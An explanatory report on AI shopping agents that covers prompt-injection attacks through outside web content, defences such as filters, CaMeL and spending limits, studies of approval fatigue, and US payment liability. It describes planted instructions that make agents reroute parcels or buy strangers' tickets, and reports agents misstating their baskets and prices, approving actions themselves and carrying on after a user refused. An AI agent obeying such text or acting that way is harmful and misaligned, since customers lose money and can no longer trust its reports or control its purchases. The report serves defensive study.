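American Banker reported that Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the American bank Truist, built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that the bank's systems would distinguish their activity from Ward's. The agents used the customer's phone, internet address and login. A criminal with a stolen login also benefits when systems cannot tell an agent from a customer, especially once banks and shops relax the defences that used to stop all automated visitors.

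Signed requests let a shop verify that an agent comes from OpenAI, which would expose a crude impostor. They wouldn't stop a criminal who opened a genuine account with an agent provider and added a stolen card, because the provider's signature would be real. Meena Athinathan of the consulting firm Cognizant wants banks to confirm that they have the right person and the right agent, that the agent has permission, and that the customer intended what it did. The customer's intent is the hardest of these to check, and it is what prompt injection attacks. Ward and Athinathan were describing a gap in banks' defences, though, not an actual theft.

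### Training and filters

Agent providers train models on examples of attacks so that the models learn to ignore them. OpenAI has also built an automated attacker, which improves through trial and error, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Training adds no delay for the customer, and it works in the browser. Saban varied the written instructions given to the models and concluded that their resistance there came from training. But up to 100% of attacks succeeded against the same models when they worked as coding agents. For a shopping agent, the main source of danger is outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 also had uneven resistance, handling attacks typed directly into the chat better than attacks that arrived through tools and outside content.

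A filter that checks each page before the agent acts on it can help even when it uses the same model as the agent. Chen and colleagues found that in about three-quarters of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, it had flagged the same page as an attack when asked separately. But filters also raise false alarms, and GPT-6 Astra, the best general model at this task, wrongly flagged about 14% of clean pages. If an agent's users visited 100,000 pages, 100 of them malicious, Astra would wrongly flag about 14,000, and blocking those pages would keep the agent out of thousands of honest shops.

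Chen and colleagues trained a much smaller model solely to detect attacks. Its false alarm rate was 1.35% when it read a page's underlying code. In the same example, it would raise about 1,350 false alarms, still far more than the number of real attacks. The model costs roughly 18 cents per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general models.

Anthropic uses one filter on incoming text and another that can block the agent's actions. With both running, none of the 1,100 attempts in its browser test succeeded against Fable 5.1. Safeguards can also interfere with one another, because Anthropic's products pass some requests to an older model when a filter flags a possible hacking or biology risk. In the browser test with the extra safeguards off, 21 of the 29 successful attacks were against those older models, which were more vulnerable.

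### Keeping strangers' text away from decisions

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues assume that a model reading a malicious page will sometimes follow the instructions on it. Their system, CaMeL, limits what can happen when it does.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy the kettle their sister recommended by email if it costs under $50, and to send it to the customer's home. One model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the kettle's name, look up the price, and buy the kettle if the price is low enough. A second model reads the email but can only return the name. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of information came from. Before the purchase, it applies fixed rules, such as requiring the delivery address to come from the customer's account. If someone has planted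 an instruction in the email to ship the kettle elsewhere, it may mislead the second model, but no step in the program lets that model change the address.

This protects the agent's plan better than the information the agent reads while carrying it out. An attacker who controls the email can still name a different kettle, and a fake shop can still report a false price. The design also makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The design is probably harder to apply to shopping on unfamiliar websites, because the agent often can't plan its next click until it has seen the page.

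Microsoft's FIDES, a related system, labels information by how trustworthy and how private it is, and uses fixed rules to block actions that would combine untrusted and private information dangerously. Microsoft also uses a lighter method called spotlighting, which marks outside text to help the model recognize it. Spotlighting is easy to add to an existing agent, but the model can still ignore the marks.

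The simplest defence is to withhold one of the agent's powers. JPMorganChase warns about agents that read untrusted text, hold private data and can act, which implies that removing any one of the three makes an attack much less useful. One agent could read reviews without access to the customer's card or inbox, then pass a single product code to a second agent that can pay but doesn't browse. Withholding powers also makes agents less convenient. OpenAI's dot, for example, can claim $300 back on a television only because it can read the receipt, check the shop's website and write to the shop.

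Some limits on an agent's powers, however, would barely inconvenience customers. A provider could let an agent send parcels only to addresses the customer has already saved, and not let it add new ones. Someone buying a present for a friend would have to type in the address once, but an attacker who had fooled the agent could not have goods sent to a new address.

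## Whether customer approval and spending limits prevent harm

The customer's approval is often the last chance to stop a bad order, whether the agent picked the wrong product or followed a stranger's hidden instruction. People are fairly good at refusing a purchase that looks wrong on the screen, but much worse at finding a mistake that takes further checking. A spending limit doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but it lets through every mistake that costs less than the limit.

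### What an approval screen has to show

Suppose an agent asks its user to approve "Coffee beans, $12". The user agrees, and a month later the shop charges $29, because the $12 was the introductory price of a subscription. The item and price on the screen were correct, but the user didn't know they were agreeing to a subscription.

To judge a purchase, a customer needs to see the exact item, its size and quantity, the full price with delivery and fees, the seller, the refund terms, and the date and price of any renewal. The customer also needs to see the delivery address, since an attacker may have changed it. The details Steele mentions for ChatGPT Wallet are the items and the total. A screen that showed only these wouldn't reveal the $29 renewal. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, guidance from the law firm Goodwin for payment companies and merchants, recommends alerting users to unfavourable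 terms and showing them the refund policy before the agent completes the purchase.

These details should come from the shop's basket, because the agent's account of what it did can be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who used a web agent to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two.

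A fingerprint or face scan shows that someone whose fingerprint or face is stored on the phone was present and agreed, which stops a thief or a hijacked agent from approving an order alone. But the scan would also succeed if that person had misread the price or hadn't looked at the screen.

### How well people notice mistakes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people get so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. The largest test of it comes from coding rather than shopping. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session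 and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers refused only six commands that the check would have allowed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. But real users of the coding agent approve 97% of its requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but some users have stopped reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working on people's files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. A request like "Buy this kettle for $45" is much easier to understand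 than a command, so shoppers may do better than these figures suggest.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an agent doing everyday tasks. The simulated day included 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the participants had asked for. In the group of 34 that had to approve every action, 12 people accepted $12 travel insurance nobody had requested, and 11 accepted a $25 airport lounge pass. The group therefore refused these two purchases about two-thirds of the time. No real money was involved, and some people may have decided they wanted the insurance after all.

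An unrequested lounge pass is easy to spot because the approval request mentions it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. They fixed only 28 of 71 such defects, even though the researchers had warned them that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. When the checks failed visibly, participants readily recognized that something was wrong.

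Seeing a visible failure didn't make participants better at finding hidden defects overall. They caught about four in ten both before and after one. Timing may have mattered, since they caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had six people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Discovering one wrong order may therefore not make a shopper better at catching the next hidden mistake.

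A shopping mistake can be as hard to see as those defects. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also had people use their web agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. The task required checking prices, ages and the number of visits. Ten of 12 attempts ended with the wrong answer, even though the participants worked at a large technology company and could watch the agent. The researchers later tested a clearer display with another 12 people. Compared with people using the old display, those using the new one found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error.

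*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence to supervised shopping. The researchers built websites, including shops, with 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as boxes ticked in advance. Each of 22 people did half the tasks alone and, for the rest, supervised OpenAI's Operator through recordings. People supervising the agent avoided ten of the manipulations more often than people working alone, did equally well on four, and did worse on two. The share who avoided the trap rose from 33% to 80% for boxes ticked in advance, but only from 20% to 33% for information hidden where few people would look. Part of the improvement may be due to Operator itself, since it handled the pages before anyone judged its work.

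Supervising Operator also led people to look at fewer products. Several inspected only the product it had selected, and one person said afterwards that they hadn't seen the others. An approval screen that shows only one product can have the same effect.

### Approval compared with spending limits

In a standing permission, a limit on the amount stops expensive orders. A list of approved merchants keeps the agent away from fake shops, unless someone has added one to the list. An expiry date prevents purchases after the customer has forgotten about the agent. If the card network enforces a limit on categories, it may know only the type of shop and not the items bought, so permission to buy groceries might also cover a television from a supermarket.

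A purchase can stay within all of these limits and still make no sense. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that follows all the traveller's instructions when booking a connecting flight, but leaves one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. An approval request might have prevented this, if the traveller had noticed the times.

This example uses invented figures to compare the two safeguards. A household's agent makes 40 purchases a month at $7 each and gets 2% of them wrong, which comes to 40 errors in 50 months. The household loses $7 on each of 39 errors. In the other, the agent orders a $600 coffee machine instead of coffee filters, and the household can't return it. Customer approval catches half of all errors, whatever they cost. The alternative is a spending limit of $75 per purchase and $300 a month.

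| Safeguard | Expected loss over 50 months | Average per month | Largest possible loss in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $873 | $17.46 | Whatever the card allows |
| Approval of every purchase | $436.50 | $8.73 | Whatever the card allows |
| Spending limits | $273 | $5.46 | $300 |
| Both | $136.50 | $2.73 | $300 |

The limits reduce the loss more than approval does here only because they block the purchase of the coffee machine. If the agent never made an expensive mistake, approval would halve the loss, while the limits would save nothing. With these figures, the limits have the lower expected loss whenever the one large error costs more than $273.

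The worst cases differ more. With limits alone, an attacker who controlled the agent could waste the whole $300, for example on four orders of $75, and again the next month if nobody checked the card statement. With approval alone, a bad order would go through only if the household accepted it, which is less likely, but one careless tap could cost $600 or $2,000. The table leaves out harm from other account actions, such as cancelling an insurance policy.

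Approving 40 purchases at 30 seconds each also takes 20 minutes a month, and once the limits are in place, it saves the household only another $2.73. That saving would fall to about 74 cents if people caught just 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, or rise to about $3.60 if they caught two-thirds, as Yan's participants did with the unrequested purchases. For small, routine orders, approval loses most of its value once a cap has removed the expensive mistakes.

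A tight cap also blocks a $90 vacuum cleaner that the household needs. A compromise is to ask the household to approve orders above $75 instead of refusing them. The household would then see a few requests a year, all for purchases large enough to be worth checking.

The level of the cap matters too, because an agent may treat every price below it as equally acceptable. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) gave 16 models simulated shopping decisions and the customer's price limit. The models bought products priced above the limit less than 1% of the time. When their instructions encouraged them to act alone, prices below the limit made almost no difference to whether they bought, even at 90% of the maximum. A customer who sets a $75 cap to be safe but expects to pay about $20 should therefore tell the agent both figures.

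Models were much less careful about refunds. Under the instruction that gave them the most freedom, they held back from only 17% of final-sale clothing purchases and 10% of non-refundable hotel bookings. The models tested included GPT-5.5 but not the newest ones. A customer who cares about returns needs a separate rule for them, and software should enforce that rule where it can.

### Asking only when it matters

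Goodwin suggests pausing for confirmation when the merchant or amount is unusual. Shimizu and colleagues tested pausing when information is missing. A second, cheaper model read the product information and made the agent ask the customer whenever that information left one of the customer's concerns unresolved. For example, the agent would check with a customer who often finds shoes too narrow if reviews disagreed about a pair's width. In their test, the check caught every such case and led to about a quarter as many questions as confirming every purchase. But the researchers had written the gaps into the product descriptions themselves, so gaps on real shop pages may be harder to catch. The check also didn't cover refund terms.

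People differ in when they want an agent to ask before buying. Fifteen people judged 270 shopping and hotel scenarios for Shimizu and colleagues, imagining themselves as the customer. Even when the product suited the customer, the price was normal and returns were allowed, 37 of 63 answers were against letting the agent buy it without asking. Software trained on 30 to 40 of a person's answers correctly predicted that person's other answers about 79% of the time. For the one person who judged every scenario, answers about clothes were little help in predicting answers about hotels.

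An agent could also learn from what the customer approves. Yan suggests that after repeated approvals for the same recipient, the system could propose a narrow rule for the customer to confirm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studied software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or pressure to finish the work. An agent that learned directly from such approvals could treat inattention as permission. It would be safer to ask the customer to confirm the rule separately, when they aren't trying to complete an order.

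Customers who can set firm rules don't always do so. Another 35 people in Yan's experiment set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was already at work. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action individually. Yan's data don't show why, but setting rules may have made people feel protected. Participants in all the groups reported similarly high levels of control.

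The rules didn't reliably save time either. They cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but people who used them spent 129 seconds in total, including setting the rules, compared with 142 seconds for those who approved everything. The saving would probably grow over months of use, because customers set the rules only once. The four categories were also broad and had no dollar amounts, so the experiment is weak evidence against a $75 cap.

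Customers need to know if software decides when to ask for their approval. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that Claude sometimes approved an action itself under a setting called "Needs approval", for example when it created an email draft. Users couldn't turn this off without blocking the tool or withdrawing its access. In October, Anthropic announced that automated checks would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its plans. The testers' results give some support for that change, but they came from dangerous commands in coding, and a check that recognizes a destructive command may not catch an order for shoes in the wrong size.

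### Time to cancel, and a way to stop

For reversible actions, Yan proposes a countdown during which the customer can cancel. An agent might tell the customer at noon that it will order printer ink at one o'clock, then place the order unless the customer cancels. The customer doesn't have to spend time approving correct orders and can stop a wrong one before it reaches the shop. Yan hasn't tested the idea. It would fail if the customer was asleep or in a meeting, and it doesn't suit purchases such as the last seat on a flight, which might sell within the hour.

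Too many notifications could cause the same fatigue as too many approval requests. A daily summary would be enough for purchases like paper towels, but a new seller, a non-refundable booking or a change of address should trigger an immediate alert. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing customers whether an action can be undone, and adding a stronger warning or a second confirmation if it can't. An agent could then ask twice before booking a non-refundable holiday but skip confirmation for a basket the customer can still change.

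Goodwin advises providers to keep a record of what the customer reviewed and authorized, when, and under what conditions. The customer should be able to read it without technical help, and it should include the shop's confirmation as well as the agent's summary. Such a record would have exposed Operator's false report of what the eggs cost by showing the shop's total beside it.

Customers also need to be able to withdraw permission. Goodwin recommends that a withdrawal take effect before the agent's next transaction. Michael and Roesner found that users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, couldn't withdraw its access to a folder within the app after granting it. New sessions started without access, but old sessions still had it when users reopened them. A shopping agent could create a similar problem if its "stop" button cancelled the payment token but left the agent logged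 in to a shop with a saved card. The button should cancel the token, log the agent out, and list any orders the agent has already placed so that the customer can cancel them.

Refusing a purchase doesn't necessarily stop an agent either. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* described refusing several requests, but the agent continued another way. A shopper who rejects a $140 pair of shoes could mean "find a cheaper pair" or "I don't want shoes any more". If the approval screen had a separate button for each answer, the agent wouldn't have to guess which one the shopper meant.

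Sometimes the agent should hand the decision back before it reaches checkout. Tang and colleagues' participants were happy to let an agent search and fill in forms, but many wanted to choose the product themselves, and one asked for the top three choices. Picking one of three kettles takes more thought than pressing "approve" and shows the customer some of the alternatives, while the agent still does the searching and form-filling. A company's agent may instead refer a large refund to an employee. An employee who approves refunds all day could become as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, so the company should send only the doubtful cases.

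### Shared accounts, children and people under pressure

These experiments didn't test how well approval protects children or people pressured by someone else. Yan recruited only adults. ChatGPT Wallet and Muse exclude under-18s, but a child could still use an adult's device. If a family tablet accepts a child's fingerprint as well as a parent's, the child may be able to pass the fingerprint check. A separate account with a low limit and a few approved shops would protect the family better than a fingerprint check on a shared account.

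In a shared household, the person who approves an order may not be the one who pays for it or knows what is needed. One partner might approve a repeat order that the other has just cancelled. Notifying both partners would help with mix-ups like this, but it could also reveal a private purchase to a partner who controls the other's money.

A scammer on the phone can talk a frightened person through every step of approving a payment, including the fingerprint check. The person may understand the screen, which may show the correct amount and seller, and still approve because they believe a lie about why they must pay. A clearer screen would do little to help them. A delay on large payments to new recipients gives them time to call someone, and some people might choose to have a trusted relative approve such payments too. They could arrange this in advance, when nobody is hurrying them, and keep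 the right to withdraw it.

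## Who pays when a customer's agent buys the wrong thing

Suppose a customer tells an agent to book a flight for at most $400, and it buys a non-refundable ticket for $640. Airlines in the United States generally let passengers cancel within 24 hours if they book at least a week ahead, but this customer finds the mistake after two days. They have overspent by $240 if the flight suits them, or lost the full $640 if it leaves on a day they can't travel.

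The customer gave the limit in words, under a standing permission, and nothing in the payment system enforced it. A payment token capped at $400 would have blocked the purchase. If the agent had asked for approval and the customer had confirmed the $640 price without reading it, the customer would have authorized the payment and had few grounds to dispute it.

In the United States, the customer's rights against the bank depend on the type of card. Regulation E sets the detailed rules for debit cards under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, and Regulation Z sets them for credit cards under the Truth in Lending Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes both regulations with official comments on how to apply them.

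### Paying by debit card

Regulation E limits what a customer can lose through an unauthorized transaction, and the limit depends on how quickly the customer reports the problem (eCFR, *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*). A customer who tells the bank within two business days of learning that their card is lost or stolen is liable for at most $50, and one who takes longer can be liable for up to $500. After the bank sends a statement showing an unauthorized payment, the customer has 60 days to report it. If they miss that deadline, they are liable for the full amount of any later payments that the bank can show would have been prevented by reporting on time.

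A customer who reports a theft late may still be liable for less than $500. The CFPB's comments use the case of a card stolen on Monday, where the customer learns of the theft that day and tells the bank on Friday. If the thief spent $640 on Tuesday, the customer would be liable for $50, because the purchase fell within the first two business days. If the thief spent it on Thursday, the customer would be liable for $500.

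The person whose agent bought the ticket gets these limits only if the purchase was unauthorized. CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines an unauthorized payment as one that someone other than the customer made without actual authority and that gave the customer no benefit. The definition excludes payments by anyone the customer has given an "access device", such as a debit card or PIN. If a customer lends a card to a relative or co-worker who then spends more than agreed, the customer is "fully liable".

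If that exception covers AI agents, the customer has to pay the whole $640, as they would if they had lent the card to their brother. The exception ends when the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer make payments. Disconnecting the agent in the provider's app may not end it, because the bank might never find out. A customer who no longer trusts an agent should also tell the bank.

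Regulation E gives debit card customers no general right to dispute a purchase for being the wrong one. They can ask the bank for a chargeback, but whether they can get one depends on the card network's rules.

### How settled the debit card rules are

In June 2026 Goodwin described liability between customers and their banks as "largely settled". On its reading, a customer who gives their credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is responsible for what that party does with them, unless the customer has withdrawn permission and told the bank, or the bank has broken its own security procedures. Five months earlier, the Consumer Bankers Association had called the law's application to agents "uncertain" and asked whether a customer who authorizes an AI agent has provided an access device at all.

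One reason for doubt is that the exception concerns a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organization, and an AI model is neither. But even if the exception doesn't apply, the customer could still bear the $640. If the agent is just a tool, the customer used it to make the payment, much as they would use a scheduled bank payment. The payment then wasn't unauthorized, because nobody else made it.

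A court could instead decide that the agent provider made the payment. The provider is a company, so it counts as a person. If the customer gave it an access device, the exception applies and the customer still bears the $640. To win, the customer would have to show that the provider made the payment, that the customer hadn't given it an access device, and that the customer got no benefit from the ticket. A customer who took the flight would find it hard to argue the last point.

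Regulation E defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access that "may be used by the consumer" to make electronic payments. A bank password or debit card number clearly fits this definition, but a restricted payment token may not. Visa's *Security and Trust* describes tokens tied to one agent. The customer can't type such a token into a checkout, and the card network issued it, so it is debatable whether the customer "used" it or gave it to anyone. The bank would reply that the token is still a means of access to the account, that the customer used it through the agent, and that the customer made the token possible by adding a card.

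The customer's argument could greatly change the result, because the $50 and $500 limits apply only to payments that involve an access device. If the token isn't one and the payment was unauthorized, a customer who reports it within the 60 days bears none of the loss. Customers who chose the more secure way to pay would then also have more legal protection, which seems sensible, though a court might not rule that way.

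Goodwin is probably right about agents that use a bank password or a saved debit card, but it is too confident about agents that use tokens, as the newest products do. The bank must also prove that a payment was authorized, as the Consumer Bankers Association points out, and that may be harder when the bank never saw the customer's instruction. The association's doubts deserve some weight because its members would benefit if the law were as clear as Goodwin suggests.

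The law firm FBT Gibbons agrees with Goodwin about the likely result but not about how settled it is. In *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, it considers an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price, and concludes that the payment may well count as authorized. It calls this a gap in Regulation E that no regulator has addressed.

### Paying by credit card

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, use is unauthorized if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. State law determines whether someone had that authority.

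Actual authority is what the cardholder allowed, which here is a ticket for up to $400. Implied authority covers whatever the task reasonably requires, such as paying the airport taxes included in the fare. Apparent authority depends on what the seller could reasonably believe from the cardholder's conduct. The airline received a working card with the right name and billing address, and saw no sign of a $400 limit. The agent therefore probably had apparent authority to spend $640, even though the cardholder had forbidden it.

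In *Stieger v. Chevy Chase Sav. Bank, FSB*, a 1995 case about charges another person had made, the court noted that federal law doesn't limit a cardholder's liability for charges made with apparent authority. Regulation Z's comments treat a relative who overspends the same way Regulation E's do. The cardholder is liable until they tell the card issuer that the relative may no longer use the card.

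Apparent authority can also grow over time. American courts have found it where a cardholder kept paying statements without questioning another person's charges. Someone who lets an agent buy things for six months without ever reading the statements may therefore find it harder to dispute the seventh month's purchases.

A credit card customer can also claim a billing error. CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* covers charges for goods or services that the customer didn't accept, or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, such as when the seller sends the wrong quantity, delivers late or delivers to the wrong place. The customer must write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge, but needn't contact the seller first. The issuer then has two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days, to resolve the claim. In the meantime, the customer doesn't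 have to pay the disputed amount, and the issuer can't report it as overdue. A debit card customer is in a weaker position during a dispute because the money has already left their account.

This right doesn't fit the flight well. The airline delivered the ticket the agent ordered, at the agreed price. The customer's complaint is that the agent ignored its instructions, not that the airline broke the agreement. The claim would be much stronger if the agent had ordered a $400 ticket and the airline had charged $640. It would also be stronger if a parcel contained a different lamp from the one the agent ordered, but not if the agent had ordered the wrong lamp.

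The customer might say they never accepted the ticket. But the rule also covers acceptance by the customer's "designee", someone they have chosen to act for them. An airline could argue that the agent was the designee and accepted the ticket when the confirmation arrived.

Regulation Z also lets cardholders raise against the card issuer any complaint about a purchase that they could raise against the seller, except tort claims such as negligence. They must first try to settle the complaint with the seller. In most cases, the purchase must also cost more than $50 and take place in their home state or within 100 miles of their address. This right doesn't help here either, because an airline that sells the ticket ordered has done nothing wrong.

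### When a criminal has manipulated the agent

Now suppose hidden text on a travel website makes the agent spend the $640 on a ticket for a stranger. The customer gets no benefit from the purchase, and no one the customer trusted chose it.

With a credit card, the customer probably pays nothing. Regulation Z's comments count a transaction as unauthorized if someone obtained the card, or "otherwise initiated the transaction", through fraud. The second case fits prompt injection, where the criminal never sees the card. If a person without authority places an internet order using only the details printed on a card, the comments don't allow the issuer to charge the cardholder even $50.

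Regulation E's matching comment is narrower, covering a person who "obtained the access device from the consumer through fraud or robbery". In this attack, the criminal obtained nothing from the customer, because the agent kept the card details and used them itself. The customer can argue that the criminal made the payment, using the agent as a tool, and never had the customer's permission to do so. The bank can argue that the payment came from the agent provider, which the customer had trusted with the card. Unless a court or the CFPB settles the point, the same attack could cost a credit card customer nothing and a debit card customer $640.

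| What happened | Customer's likely loss with a debit card | Customer's likely loss with a credit card |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ignores the $400 limit | $640, unless the token argument succeeds | $640 |
| A web page makes the agent buy a stranger's ticket | Unclear, from nothing to $640 | Nothing |
| The agent buys after the customer has told the bank to refuse its payments | Nothing | Nothing |
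| The customer approves the $640 ticket without reading the price | $640 | $640 |

These are the amounts under the two federal laws, before any chargeback or voluntary refund and without subtracting the ticket's value to the customer. They are a good reason to give an agent a credit card instead of a debit card.

A stranger's name on the ticket would be useful evidence of an attack. Regulation Z suggests that issuers compare a disputed purchase with the cardholder's earlier ones and check where the seller delivered it. But an attacker who earns a commission on sales might only steer the agent to an overpriced ticket in the customer's own name. That would look like an ordinary mistake, and the customer would have received a benefit. The best evidence of manipulation would be the agent provider's record of what the agent read.

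### Whether the customer owes the airline

Even after the bank refunds the customer, the airline could still claim the fare if it has a valid contract with the customer.

Software can make contracts under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted. The law covers "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each step. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the customer's AI agent and the airline's booking system can form a contract even if nobody looked at the terms. New York has not adopted the model law, but the federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, which applies if the program's actions are legally attributable to the person who would be bound. The customer therefore can't get out of the contract just because they never saw the fare.

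Under the model law, a person who makes an error while dealing with another party's software can cancel if the software gave them no chance to correct it, they act promptly and they haven't benefited. This could help someone who typed 11 tickets instead of one. It is much less likely to help when the customer's own agent made the error, especially if the airline's checkout showed the total before payment.

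The $400 instruction matters more under the law of agency, which covers people who act for others. If a human assistant had bought the $640 ticket, the customer would owe the airline as long as the airline reasonably believed that the assistant was allowed to spend that much. The assistant would then owe the customer compensation for disobeying. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American law that courts often follow, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them rather than as agents in this sense. On that view, the customer still owes the airline but has no assistant to claim compensation from, so they have to pursue the company that provided the tool.

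The result could change if the airline had received a signed mandate with a $400 maximum, because it couldn't then reasonably believe that the agent was allowed to spend $640. The customer could still have to pay if they took the flight after discovering the mistake, because using the ticket suggests that they accepted the purchase.

### What the card networks require

Visa released a framework for agents' payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Goodwin says Visa now requires agent providers to register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user allowed, and keep records of each transaction. FBT Gibbons found no equivalent in Mastercard's public processing rules, which don't mention agents. Mastercard has instead set conditions through products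 such as Agent Pay.

Visa requires providers to enforce customers' spending limits, so a provider that let its agent spend $640 when the customer's limit was $400 may have broken Visa's rules. Visa could penalize the provider, but the penalty wouldn't refund the customer. Goodwin advises that following the networks' rules will probably spare a company fines, but won't prevent customers from claiming that it broke its contract or exceeded its authority.

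Visa's rules also make the cardholder responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", according to *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter from TinyFish, which makes web agents. A bank could cite that clause against the customer with the $640 ticket. It couldn't use the clause to take away the customer's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, because a contract can add to those rights but can't waive them. The clause will probably matter most in chargebacks that go beyond what the law requires.

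In a chargeback, the customer complains to the card issuer, which selects a reason from the network's list and takes the money back through the airline's bank. The airline can then submit evidence that the charge was valid. TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* reports that none of the reasons on Visa's or Mastercard's public lists covers an agent that misunderstood its user, and that the file has no standard place for the user's original instruction. A customer who denies making an online purchase still has to use the existing category for such claims. Both sides could be telling the truth if the airline proves that it sold the ticket that was ordered to a valid card and the customer shows a chat message with the words "at most $400".

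It isn't clear who would win a dispute over an agent's mistaken purchase. Suresh explains in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that the card issuer generally bears fraud losses when an agent and its token pass the network's checks, but the networks' frameworks don't clearly assign the loss when an agent has merely misunderstood an instruction. Suresh works for Worldpay, which processes payments for merchants and sells software for detecting agents, and warns that card issuers tend to side with their customers when nobody has a record of the instruction. Customers may therefore sometimes get money back that the law doesn't entitle them to.

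FBT Gibbons describes a related problem with how payment networks classify payments. The networks distinguish payments that a customer makes in person or online from payments that a merchant takes later under an earlier agreement, such as a monthly subscription. When an agent buys a ticket while its user is asleep, the user isn't taking part and may never have dealt with that airline. The purchase fits neither category, but the category can affect which security checks apply and what evidence counts in a dispute.

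Time limits on keeping records can also cause trouble. TinyFish reports that Visa requires order confirmations to be kept for 120 days. That is long enough for most purchases, because a customer who reads their statements will have noticed the charge by then. But someone whose agent booked the wrong date for a flight eight months away might not notice until the week before departure, when the record may no longer exist.

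Customers lose these protections if the agent pays outside the card networks. FBT Gibbons gives the example of x402, a system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets software pay websites instantly in stablecoins but has no chargebacks. If the agent had bought the $640 ticket that way, the customer would have to ask the airline for a voluntary refund or bring a claim against the agent provider.

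### What the agent provider owes

The provider made the software that exceeded the limit, so it seems the natural party to pay. Goodwin writes that "the real risk lives" in disputes between users and agent providers, because no federal payment law settles them. The result would depend on the user's instructions, how the agent interpreted them and what records exist. The customer in this example has a fairly strong case because "at most $400" is clear, but the case would be much weaker if the request had been for "a cheap flight".

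A provider can make such disputes easier to settle by offering set fields, such as a box for the maximum price. If the customer entered 400 and the agent spent 640, the software plainly failed. If the customer typed a request in their own words instead, the provider can argue about what the words meant.

Even a strong claim may not be worth pursuing. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium thought customers might be able to sue providers for negligence or for selling a defective product, but doubted many would do so over small sums, because of the time and legal fees. Most online services also bar class actions and require users to settle disputes through private arbitration, which few people would begin to recover $240.

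Providers' terms often limit how much a customer can recover as well. OpenAI's terms of use for American customers, in the version that took effect in December 2024, capped its total liability at $100 or the amount the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. A customer who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, and someone on a free plan at most $100. The $240 would cover the overspending on a usable ticket, but not the $640 cost of a useless one. OpenAI wrote those terms before Dots and ChatGPT Wallet, for a product that mostly answered questions, and a similar cap is harder to defend for an agent that can spend thousands of dollars.

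In April 2026, American Express announced a future benefit, Amex Agent Purchase Protection, that will cover eligible customers for charges resulting from an AI agent's error, according to PYMNTS's *American Express to Back Purchases Made by Customers’ AI Agents*. The customer must have authorized the agent to buy, and the agent must be registered with American Express and have sent it the customer's "authenticated purchase intent."

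If the agent had sent American Express a $400 limit and then spent $640, the error would be easy to see. But an agent that misheard "four hundred" as "seven hundred" might send the wrong limit, and the $640 purchase would appear to match the customer's wishes. The protection therefore depends on the customer confirming the instruction before the agent sends it. Suresh also notes that the promise covers the cardholder and doesn't settle what the merchant might lose.

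### How UK and EU law differ

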